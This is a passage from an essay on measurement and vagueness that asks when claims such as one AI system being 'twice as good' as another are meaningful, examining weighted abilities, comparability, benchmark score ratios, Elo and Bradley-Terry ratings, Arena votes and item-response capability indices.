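| Mixed | hard, sharp, clean, salty | divided | acceptable | marginal, better in a laboratory |
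| Subjective | good, beautiful, fun, intelligent | almost always that it is a matter of opinion | acceptable | comically bad |

The analysis compared adjectives that have units, such as "tall", with four other categories. "Full" and "empty", whose degrees people can state in percentages, didn't differ significantly from the adjectives with units (p = 0.21). Evaluative adjectives, relative adjectives without units (such as "sharp") and adjectives whose scale has only one endpoint (such as "clean") each did (p < 0.001). Solt cautions that further research might move the boundaries between the groups or make them less distinct.

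The 35 adjectives included "intelligent" but not "capable". In the dialogue for "intelligent", in the appendix to *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, one speaker calls a maths professor more intelligent than a physics professor, and the other disagrees. Participants knew nothing about what either professor was good at. If they had learned that the maths professor was better at everything relevant, more of them might have said that only one speaker could be right. So the experiment doesn't show that "A is better than B" is a matter of opinion when A is faster at both tasks.

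The experiment also offered only two answers, so participants who thought there was a right answer that nobody could find might have chosen "matter of opinion" as the closer option. And Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that people's judgments of faultless disagreement depend partly on who is speaking and on the participants' own attitudes to the subject, not only on the words. The two-answer experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't treat "more intelligent" like "taller", but weaker evidence about why.

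### What makes "twice as good" unsettled

The standard examples of vagueness are words with unclear cutoffs, such as "tall". Comparatives can be vague too. "Better" needs weights, and if the weights are unsettled, a comparison can be unsettled as well. Silk notes in *Comparative Vagueness* that linguists often assume comparatives are not vague, because "taller" needs no cutoff, but *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) treats the comparative forms of adjectives as often vague. Theories of vagueness therefore offer several ways to understand the claim that A is twice as good as B.

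Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, is the theory of vagueness closest to the working test. It uses acceptable ways of making a word precise where the test uses admissible scales. Supervaluationists call a sentence neither true nor false if it is true on some of these ways and false on others, as "A is twice as good as B" is. But "If A is twice as good as B, it is at least 1.9 times as good" is true because it holds at every weight, even though both its parts are neither true nor false. This lets supervaluationists keep nearly all ordinary reasoning.

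They also have to accept that, when the exact rule for combining speeds is open, "some weight is the lowest at which A is twice as good" can be true even though no particular weight is determinately the lowest. It is also hard to decide which weights are acceptable. "Twice as good" is true if the lowest acceptable weight for coding is 0.57, but neither true nor false if it is 0.55. People who can't agree on a weight are unlikely to agree on a precise range either.

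Timothy Williamson's 1994 book *Vagueness* defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If this view is right, the way people use "good" has fixed an exact weight for coding, although nobody chose it. If the weight is 0.55, A is 1.99 times as good as B and "twice as good" is false. If it is 0.57, the ratio is 2.02 and the claim is true. We can't know which, because a slight difference in how people used "good" would have changed the weight without our noticing.

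Epistemicism preserves all of ordinary logic, but it requires people's use of a word to determine far more than they seem to have opinions about. English speakers have applied "tall" to countless people, and one might believe that all this use somehow determines a cutoff. But their use of "good" would have to determine how much coding ability counts as much as a given amount of writing ability, and they have said very little that is relevant to this.

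Context can supply a weight when the speakers have a purpose. At a software company that gives coding a weight of 0.9, A is 2.74 times as good as B, but at a publisher that gives it 0.1, A is only 1.32 times as good. "A is twice as good as B" is therefore true at the company and false at the publisher without contradiction, just as "it's raining here" can be true in one city and false in another. But this explains only cases where the context supplies a weight. Two people comparing the systems out of curiosity may have no purpose that favours 0.6 over 0.5.

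The weights could also depend on who is judging. In Kennedy's *Two Kinds of Subjectivity* (2012), an evaluative adjective has a measure function that depends on a judge as well as on the thing judged. The verb "find" provides some evidence. "Anna finds the tripe tastier than the haggis" is good English, but "Anna finds Carla taller than David" is odd, apparently because "find" needs a judgment that can vary from person to person. Some words, such as "long", have both kinds of meaning. A flight from Chicago takes 15 hours 40 minutes to Hong Kong and 13 hours 5 minutes to Tokyo, but a passenger who flies first class to Hong Kong and economy to Tokyo can find the Tokyo flight longer.

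In the 2013 version of the paper, which Solt quotes, Kennedy adds that we can be uncertain how different judges weight the dimensions, and therefore uncertain about orderings. If an editor gives coding a weight of 0.3 and a programmer gives it 0.7, the editor can correctly deny that A is twice as good as B while the programmer correctly asserts it. It's then unclear why they seem to disagree, since each is reporting a ratio by their own weights. Kennedy leaves this question open but mentions work arguing that people can disagree even when their sentences have different contents. The editor and the programmer might be arguing about which weights to use. Solt points out that explanations based only on differences between judges are limited, because a single person can be unsure which of two shirts is dirtier. Someone with no weights for coding and writing is in the same position.

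If we extend Suppes's 1959 proposal from changes of unit to changes of weight, the claim is meaningless. In his three-valued logic, a sentence is meaningless if any part of it is, so "If A is twice as good as B, it is at least 1.9 times as good" is also meaningless, although nobody could describe a case in which it was false.

Because of this treatment of longer sentences, Suppes had to restrict the rules of logic. "Every number greater than 2 is greater than 1" is meaningful and true. Ordinary logic lets us apply it to a rock's mass and conclude that if the mass is greater than 2, it is greater than 1. But with no unit stated, "the mass is greater than 2" is meaningless, so the conclusion is too. Suppes blocked the inference by requiring every line of a proof to be meaningful. He proved that the restricted rules never lead from meaningful premises to a meaningless conclusion, but he only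 conjectured that they yield every meaningful conclusion that follows.

Applied strictly, his definition requires a sentence's truth value to be stable for all possible measurements, not just the actual ones. If A had been slower than B at writing, the truth of "A is better than B" would have depended on the weights. So that sentence is also meaningless, even though A is in fact faster at both tasks, and "four times as good" is meaningless instead of false. The definition works well for changes of unit because they affect every possible set of masses in the same way. But for unsettled weights, it rules out two verdicts that the actual speeds support, which is a reason to prefer "indeterminate" to "meaningless" here.

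### Doubling twice

People who learn that A is twice as good as B, and B is twice as good as C, will conclude that A is four times as good as C. Suppose A is 3 times as fast as B at coding and 1.2 times as fast at writing, while B is 1.2 times as fast as C at coding and 3 times as fast at writing. A is then 3.6 times as fast as C at both tasks, rather than four.

| Weight of coding | A compared with B | B compared with C | A compared with C |
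|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 2.39 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| 0.75 | 2.39 | 1.51 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 3.60 |

"A is 3.6 times as good as C" is determinately true and "A is four times as good as C" is determinately false, because the weights make no difference when the ratio is the same at every task. But neither premise of the argument is determinately false, since the first is true if coding has a weight of at least 0.56 and the second is true if it has a weight of at most 0.44.

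Supervaluationists count the argument as valid, because any weight that made both premises true would also make the conclusion true. No weight makes both premises true, so they can say that "A is twice as good as B and B is twice as good as C" is false, even though each half is neither true nor false. Epistemicists also count the argument as valid. On their view, at most one premise is true, and neither is true if the unknown weight lies between 0.44 and 0.56.

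If the weights depend on context, the argument works only if they stay the same throughout. A magazine for programmers could correctly report that A is twice as good as B, and a magazine for editors that B is twice as good as C. A reader who multiplied the figures would conclude that A is four times as good as C, which is false by either magazine's weights. The same happens if the weights vary by judge and the reader combines one judge's comparison of A and B with another's comparison of B and C.

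Suppes treats both premises as meaningless, so the argument can't use them. Their combination is also meaningless on his view, although multiplication shows that the premises can't both be true. Supervaluationism handles this case better because it explains what is wrong with the premises without assuming an unknown weight.

Multiplying ratios together can also make a claim less definite. If B had the same advantages over C as A has over B, A would be 9 times as fast as C at coding and 1.44 times as fast at writing. If coding had a weight of 0.56 or more, both premises and the conclusion would be true. But the overall ratio could be anywhere from 1.44 to 9, depending on the weights. After five such steps, as in a series of new versions of one system, it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 243.

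### Whether every comparison has an answer

So far, each weight has given a complete ordering of the systems, and the only question has been which weight to use. Some philosophers think there may be no complete ordering when abilities conflict. This dispute affects claims of "twice as good". If a system D is exactly twice as fast as B at both tasks, then D is twice as good as B at every weight, so A is at least twice as good as B if and only if A is at least as good as D. The abilities of A and D conflict, since A is 1.5 times as fast as D at coding but only 0.6 times as fast at writing.

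Dorr and colleagues argue that such comparisons always have an answer. According to their principle of Comparability, if two things can be compared with anything at all for how F they are, then one of them is at least as F as the other, where "F" is any adjective that allows degrees, such as "good" or "tall". The condition excludes pairs like the number five and a song, neither of which is as blue as anything. The adjective must also keep one meaning throughout, so the principle doesn't cover comparisons between a seminar's length in time and Fifth Avenue's length in space.

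Opponents of Dorr and colleagues often appeal to conflicting dimensions. Dorr and colleagues quote a case from the philosopher Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. Kamp thought that until someone decides how to weigh the two abilities, it isn't true that Smith is cleverer or that Jones is. Derek Parfit said much the same about comparing a short, intense pain with a long, milder one, as did Amartya Sen about comparing unequal distributions of income.

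Another common argument relies on small improvements. Suppose we can't say that either A or D is better. If they were equally good, making A 1 percent faster at both tasks would make it better than D. But the faster version of A seems just as hard to compare with D, so the conclusion is that the original A and D aren't equal and neither is better.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things with value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. In later work, Chang says that two things can be "on a par", which is different from one being better than the other or the two being equal. Dorr and colleagues count this as a rejection of Comparability, since neither of two things on a par is at least as good as the other.

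Unsettled weights provide a reply to both arguments. At every weight, A is better than D, worse than D or exactly as good, so it is determinately true that one of the three holds, although none of them determinately holds. Making A slightly faster changes the weight at which the two are equal, but the comparison remains unsettled. Dorr and colleagues assume that "either P or not P" is valid even for vague sentences, as both supervaluationists and epistemicists do. Someone who rejects that assumption would also have a reason to doubt Comparability.

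There is also a positive argument for Comparability. If A is a good system and D isn't, it sounds contradictory to add that A is no better than D. The principle here is that a good thing is always better than one that isn't good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) identify it as the starting point of one set of Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's arguments, and defend incomparability against those arguments. An opponent who keeps the principle has to say that two incomparable systems are either both good or both not good. Then if A and a much slower version of A were both incomparable with D, they would also have to be both good or both not good, which would rule out many places where we might want to draw the line between good systems and the rest. The opponent can instead reject the principle and explain why its exceptions sound contradictory.

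If Comparability is right, A is either at least twice as good as B or at most twice as good, though nobody can say which without weights. Comparability still doesn't establish a ratio scale, because a complete ordering is only an ordinal scale. If A and D are incomparable or on a par, both claims about A and B are false, so "A is twice as good as B" is false rather than indeterminate. No single measure function could then represent how good the systems are, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of measure functions, one for each weight, still could. A could also still be 3.6 times as good as C, since that comparison involves no conflict.

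Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, offer a more graded description. They call one thing better than another only if every permissible ranking of the two puts it higher, and "almost better" if nearly all do. If every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible and we spread the weights evenly, A ranks above D at 44 percent of them. If only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are permissible, the share falls to 36 percent. The share measures the support for "twice as good" among the permissible weights, but it depends on which weights we permit and how we spread them.

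Comparability could also matter to a buyer choosing between A and D at the same price. In a related paper, *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that comparability and some further premises together imply that there is almost always a single thing we ought to do. The buyer would then almost always have one right choice, even if nobody could work out which. If A and D are on a par, choosing either could be reasonable.

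## Benchmark percentages and head-to-head ratings

Many claims that one AI system is some number of times as capable as another start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Suppose system A answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and system B answers 90. A's accuracy is 1.06 times B's, and A makes half as many errors (5 against 10). The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They are 19 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B, so A's odds are 2.1 times B's.

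All three ratios have definite values because they come from counting answers, and no change of unit affects them. But they compare different quantities. A customer who pays for each correct answer gets 6 percent more of them from A, while an employee who has to fix every wrong answer has half as much work with A. Someone could cite the errors or the odds to call A "twice as capable", or the accuracy to call the two systems nearly equal.

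### Floors, ceilings and the choice of questions

Accuracy has a true zero, since a system can get no answers right, but a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. Most ten-year-olds would score 0 on a university physics exam, and so would most five-year-olds, who know less. If one child then learned enough to get a single question right, the ratio of the new score to the old would be infinite. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent. Subtracting 25 from A's 95 and B's 90 leaves 70 and 65, a ratio of 1.08.

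Scores near the top of the scale are also hard to compare. Two systems that both score 100 may differ greatly on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as scores rise. If the key is wrong on 3 of the 100 questions, and both systems lose marks for answering those correctly, only 7 of B's 10 recorded errors are real, and only 2 of A's 5. B then makes 3.5 times as many errors as A instead of twice as many.

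Even without such mistakes, the ratios depend on which questions the test's makers included. Suppose A and B solve the same 80 easy questions. The makers could drop those 80, or add 100 questions that neither system can solve.

| Test | B's score | A's score | Accuracy, A to B | Errors, A to B | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 questions | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Without the 80 easy questions | 50% | 75% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
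| With 100 impossible questions added | 45% | 47.5% | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The systems are the same in every row. Dropping questions that both solve doesn't change the error ratio, and adding questions that neither solves doesn't change the accuracy ratio, but no column stays the same under both changes. Choosing the questions is much like choosing weights for coding and writing. A ratio of scores therefore has a definite value for a given test, but it is a ratio of capability only if there is a reason to prefer one mix of questions over the others.

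### Strengths from wins and losses

Games don't require anyone to choose questions, because the players test each other. If we ignore draws for now, the odds that A beats B are A's probability of winning divided by B's. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such contests in 1952. We can derive it from one assumption, the product rule, which is that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1.

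Pick any player R as a reference, and define each player's strength as that player's odds against R. Write a and b for the strengths of A and B. By the product rule,

odds that A beats B = (odds that A beats R) × (odds that R beats B) = a × (1/b) = a/b.

So the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, and the probability that A wins is a/(a + b). Choosing a reference player who is twice as strong halves every player's strength value but leaves the ratios unchanged. A player who always loses has zero strength. Strength therefore has a ratio scale, which the product rule justifies in the same way that laying rods end to end justifies one for length.

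If A has twice B's strength, A has twice B's odds against every opponent. Where B has a 10 percent chance of winning, A has 18 percent. Where B has 50 percent, A has 67 percent, and where B has 90 percent, A has 95 percent. On benchmarks, A's odds of answering correctly are not a fixed multiple of B's. The odds ratio in the table moved from 2.1 to 3.0 to 1.1 as the questions changed, so a benchmark doesn't work like another opponent that a system beats whenever it answers correctly. A would have the same multiple of B's odds on every question only if all the questions separated strong systems from weak ones equally sharply.

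The product rule can also fail between players. In an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve, and the better performance wins. Suppose A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats a weak player at 9 to 1. The product rule gives A odds of 18 to 1 against the weak player, while Thurstone's model gives about 22 to 1, so in his model "twice the odds against any opponent" is false of A and B. Replacing the normal curve with another one, the double exponential, turns Thurstone's model into the product rule. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that for paired contests other curves do the same. So even a perfect fit to the win rates wouldn't determine how the players' performances are distributed.

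The definition of "strength" is also a convention, like the choice between laying rods end to end and at right angles. If we defined it so that the odds equal the square of the ratio of the players' strengths, a player who wins at 4 to 1 would be twice as strong as the opponent instead of four times as strong. "Twice as strong" therefore depends on this choice, unlike "twice the odds".

### Elo ratings

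Chess federations report strength on a logarithmic scale named after Arpad Elo. A player's rating is

R = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant,

so the expected score of A against B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)). Doubling strength adds 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points.

| Elo gap | Ratio of strengths | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
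| 120 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

If the Elo model fits, a player rated 2000 has 316 times the strength of one rated 1000, not twice. Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of strength, just as temperatures on Thomson's 1848 scale rise with the logarithm of the temperature in kelvins. The ratio of two ratings has no meaning, because the constant that sets the level of the ratings is as arbitrary as the zero of the Celsius scale. AI leaderboards use the same scale and have to pick a constant too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users compare AI models, sets the average model at 1000 and calls that value "only a reference point". According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), the best-known leaderboard of this kind gave one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114.

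Ratings are also relative. If every player's strength doubled overnight, the odds would stay the same, and so would the ratings. Something like this may have happened in chess after the autumn of 2020, when much better engines became freely available for training. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the share of drawn games rose by 4.3 percentage points. After the change, players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, which suggests that players across the rating range improved together. The pandemic disrupted tournaments in the same period, so engines may not be the whole explanation. Two ratings are therefore not enough to support the claim that this year's champion is twice as strong as the champion of 1990. The claim also requires a chain of games connecting the two, and players whose strength did not change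 in the years between.

### Whether strength at a game is skill

Treating strength as capability is most defensible in games. Someone who wins more at chess is better at chess, and the results are not just evidence of some separate ability. If that is right, a player with twice another's odds of winning against every opponent could fairly count as twice as good.

But the odds depend on what counts as one contest. If A beats B in two games out of three, A's odds are 2 to 1. With the same players, A wins a best-of-three match with probability 20/27, or odds of 2.9 to 1, and a best-of-seven match at 4.8 to 1, though neither player has improved. The product rule also can't hold exactly for both single games and matches. If it holds for games, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 4 to 1 in single games and 8.6 to 1 in best-of-three matches, but multiplying the match odds predicts 8.2 to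 1. Whether one player is "twice as good at tennis" as another thus depends on whether we count points, sets or matches, and only custom determines which of these matters.

The difficulty is greater with chess engines. Two hypothetical engines beat a human champion in every game unless they blunder, in which case they lose. The first blunders once in 1,000 games and the second once in a million. Their odds against the champion are 999 to 1 and 999,999 to 1, so by that measure the second engine is about 1,000 times as strong, a gap of 1,200 Elo points. Yet the champion would hardly notice which engine they were playing. The factor of 1,000 is a ratio of error rates, and few people would say that making an already rare blunder rarer makes an engine 1,000 times better at chess.

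If the two engines play each other and every game without a blunder ends in a draw, the second engine still wins about 1,000 times for each loss, but 99.9 percent of the games are draws. When a draw counts as half a point, as in chess tournaments, the second engine scores 50.05 percent. Its odds are then 1.002 to 1, a gap of less than one Elo point. Whether it is 1,000 times as strong as the first engine or practically equal depends on how one counts draws.

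Real engine matches have the same problem in a milder form. DeepMind (2018) reported that its program AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. That is about 26 wins for every loss, but if each of the 839 draws counts as half a point for each side, the ratio of points is only 1.35 to 1. In a test discussed in the forum post *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025), a newer Stockfish won 1,605 games against version 17, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285. Engine testers often play each opening twice, with the colours swapped, and count which engine did better over the pair, so this match yields a third ratio, of pairs won to pairs lost.

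| Match | Wins to losses | Odds with draws as half points | Pairs won to pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2018 | 26 | 1.35 | not reported |
| Newer Stockfish against Stockfish 17, 2025 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 4.2 |
| Stockfish 18 against 17 | not reported | up to 1.30 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 against 18 | not reported | up to 1.29 | more than 3 |

The last two rows come from the Stockfish team's announcements of version 18, with a gain of up to 46 Elo points, and version 19, with a gain of up to 44. Counting pairs of games gives the largest ratio in the 2025 match because an opening often favours one side, and when each engine wins with that side, the two wins cancel within the pair. So the newer engine was 1.3, 1.6 or 4.2 times as good as version 17, and each figure accurately summarises the same 4,902 games.

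A better model of draws can resolve part of this. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, describes a rating system built for the international federation for correspondence chess, which adopted it in 2023. The federation's players may use engines and can take days over a move. About 95 percent of games between its top players end in draws, and the old Elo system had stopped distinguishing them. If two players draw 95 percent of their games and one wins twice as often as the other, counting draws as half points puts them 6 Elo points apart, compared with 120 if they never drew. Glickman looked at 149,731 games between players 50 points apart and found that draws became steadily more common as the players' average rating rose. His model therefore lets the chance of a draw grow with strength. Apart from the advantage of the white pieces,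 the model's ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of the players' strengths, however many games are drawn.

Glickman's model gives a good reason to use the ratio of wins to losses for predicting results. It doesn't show that the ratio measures skill at chess in some further sense, and it has fewer decisive games to draw on as play approaches perfection. If two engines never beat each other, the ratio is undefined. So in games, "twice the odds of winning" has a definite meaning once the contest and the treatment of draws are fixed, but "twice as good" does only if players agree to use it to mean twice the odds of winning.

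### Votes on AI answers

The leaderboard that scored Mixtral belongs to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports the result in Elo-style points. A model 120 points above another should get twice as many votes when the two are compared.

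The inference from strength to capability is much weaker here than in chess, because winning votes isn't what "capable" means. Users may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and they vote on whatever prompts they happen to bring. *RSI Arena* (2026), which reports on a smaller arena, estimates how style affects votes and finds that answers with more list items did better in both stages of its experiment. It therefore publishes ratings with and without an adjustment for style. If a developer can raise a model's strength by training it to use bullet points, its strength could double without any new ability. The adjusted rating is probably closer to what most people mean by capability, but it still measures how much users like the answers.

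Ties are common here too, and the odds depend on how they are counted. When A wins 40 votes, loses 20 and ties 40, its odds are 2 to 1 ignoring ties and 1.5 to 1 counting each tie as half a win. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes in which 30 to 40 percent were ties. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones, but hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions 1 to 3 percent more accurate in relative terms. Ties therefore seem to depend more on the prompt than on how evenly matched the models are, which is a reason to leave them out of the ratio.

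### Whether the votes fit the model

"Twice the odds against any opponent" is true of two models only if the product rule holds for them. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the rule on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and Arena votes. For most of them, they estimated ratings from one part of the data and checked whether those ratings improved predictions of the rest beyond a fresh Bradley–Terry fit. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the ratings shouldn't help. They rejected the model for all eight sets, using a somewhat different method for Arena. However, large samples can reveal tiny departures from a model, and simple Elo ratings still predicted results better than more flexible systems in most of the games, so the Bradley–Terry model is often a close approximation even though it is false.

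Differences among users are one source of misfit. Suppose half the users are programmers who prefer A to B at 4 to 1 and B to C at 4 to 1, and half are writers who find all three models equal. The product rule holds within each group. In the pooled votes, A beats B and B beats C with 65 percent each, or 1.86 to 1. The rule then predicts 3.4 to 1 for A against C, but the pooled votes give 2.6 to 1. The pooled ratio of 1.86 for A against B also describes neither group, since the ratio is 4 for programmers and 1 for writers.

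*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found large differences of this kind among about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so chance must account for part of the spread. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a single ranking of Arena models, a sizeable group of users can also prefer a lower-ranked model to all the top ones.

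A worse failure would be a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists one among three weak models in early Arena data, though chance can produce a cycle when two models have met only a few times. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that once such patterns exist, ratings depend on who plays whom. If each model in the cycle beats the next at 2 to 1 and all pairs meet equally often, all three get the same rating. If A and C never meet, A is rated four times as strong as C, even though C would beat A two times in three.

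The most detailed test so far, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), used 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. For each pair of models, it compared the direct results with the odds implied by results against shared opponents. The two agreed well on average for models from different families, but not for models from the same family. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of 7,797 votes, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3 percent. In odds, that is 1.8 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

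A long-standing idea from the theory of choice probably explains this. Two similar answers share most of their strengths and faults, so voters decide on the few points where they differ, and the better answer wins more reliably. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times what the scores implied, so implied odds of 2 to 1 would become about 2.6 to 1. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes in the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. These figures exclude ties, and counting ties as half wins lowers the first factor to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a weaker effect in the same direction. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models.

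So Arena scores support rough ratios between unrelated models and are least reliable for comparing a new version with the old one, which is the comparison developers most like to advertise. More votes against other opponents don't remove the bias. In simulations, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between the two versions are enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. If the new version won two thirds of those votes, its developer could say that users prefer its answers about twice as often as the old version's, with a likely range of roughly 1.8 to 2.3.

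## Capability indices that infer a latent trait

Arena votes measure how often users prefer one system's answers to another's, not whether those answers are right. Benchmarks measure correctness, but the ratio between two systems' scores changes with the questions on the test. A capability index uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each system is. It treats capability as a latent trait, a property that researchers don't observe directly but infer from performance on many test items.

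A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's published scores for systems released up to December 2025, GPT-5 had 150 and the original GPT-4 had 125.8. GPT-5's score is 1.19 times GPT-4's, but that ratio depends on choices unrelated to either system.

### Stitching benchmarks together

The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A student who gets 60 percent on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80 percent on an easy exam. If other students have taken both exams, their results show how much harder the first one is.

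Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI. They gave each system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent. This curve is the link function, which connects the latent trait to the chance of success. The same equation is simpler in terms of odds:

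odds of success = e^(s(C − D)).

Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting score. The slope determines the size of that factor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
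|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Growth in the odds from 140 to 150 | 2.2 times | 8.2 times |

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. The fit can compare two systems that share no benchmark as long as other systems link their benchmarks.

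### Where the zero and the unit come from

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes leaves the predicted scores unchanged too. The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so someone has to choose them.

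Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4 has 1.60, a ratio of 1.66 instead of 1.19. For the public index, Epoch AI first sets the sum of the difficulties to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1. It then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If it had chosen 20 and 40, GPT-5's number would be twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the index would fit the benchmark scores equally well.

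"GPT-5 is twice as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is therefore indeterminate on this index. Epoch AI agrees that a single value is meaningless by itself, but it calls the scale linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On this view, capability has an interval scale, though Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

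### What the scores leave open

We can rewrite the model by replacing each capability C with a strength S = e^C, and each difficulty D with T = e^D. The odds of success become

odds of success = (S / T)^s.

Both formulas make the same predictions. In a fit that includes older systems, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.62. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the original formula predicts a score of 83 percent. GPT-4's strength is e^1.62, or 5.05, so the new formula gives odds of 5.05 to 1, which is also 83 percent. But comparisons between systems change, as the same fit shows for GPT-4, GPT-5 and an early version of GPT-3.

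| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 | Second jump compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 20C + 100 | 120.2 | 132.4 | 152.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| Strength, e^C | 2.75 | 5.05 | 13.6 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Strength squared | 7.54 | 25.5 | 185 | 7.2 times | 8.9 times |

If success must depend on capability minus difficulty, only the first two scales are admissible, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues note, however, that many people were less impressed by the second jump. If success may also depend on capability divided by difficulty, the last two scales are admissible too, and the second jump has no definite size relative to the first. Torgerson made the same point about loudness when he called the choice between ratios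 and differences a decision.

Strengths are easiest to interpret when every slope is equal. We can then set the common slope to 1, and a system with twice the strength has twice the odds on every question, as in the strength-ratio model for games. When slopes differ, no single factor describes a system's lead. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplies the expected odds by 5 on WeirdML and by 67 on ARC-AGI. We could choose the unit so that the ratio of strengths matches either factor, or some average of the two, and the predictions would be equally good.

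A rise from 130 to 150 increases the log-odds by twice as much as a rise from 130 to 140 on every benchmark, even when the slopes differ. The increases are 1.6 and 0.8 on WeirdML, and 4.2 and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. So "this system gained twice as many points as that one" is a determinate claim about log-odds on benchmarks, if the logistic curve is right.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The line accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores, and the logistic curve for 86 percent. On a single benchmark, a rise from 85 to 95 percent is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 60 percent under the straight line, but three times as large under the logistic curve. Using many benchmarks limits the disagreement, because a system near the ceiling of one test may be in the middle of another. The long-run trend is probably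 similar under both models, but comparisons between small gaps may differ.

Both curves also assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken proposed a method for tests and questionnaires that lets each item have its own increasing curve. If each benchmark can have its own curve, we can stretch the capability scale in any way that preserves order and reshape the curves to keep the same predictions, so the scores support only a ranking.

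### IQ and Michell's objection

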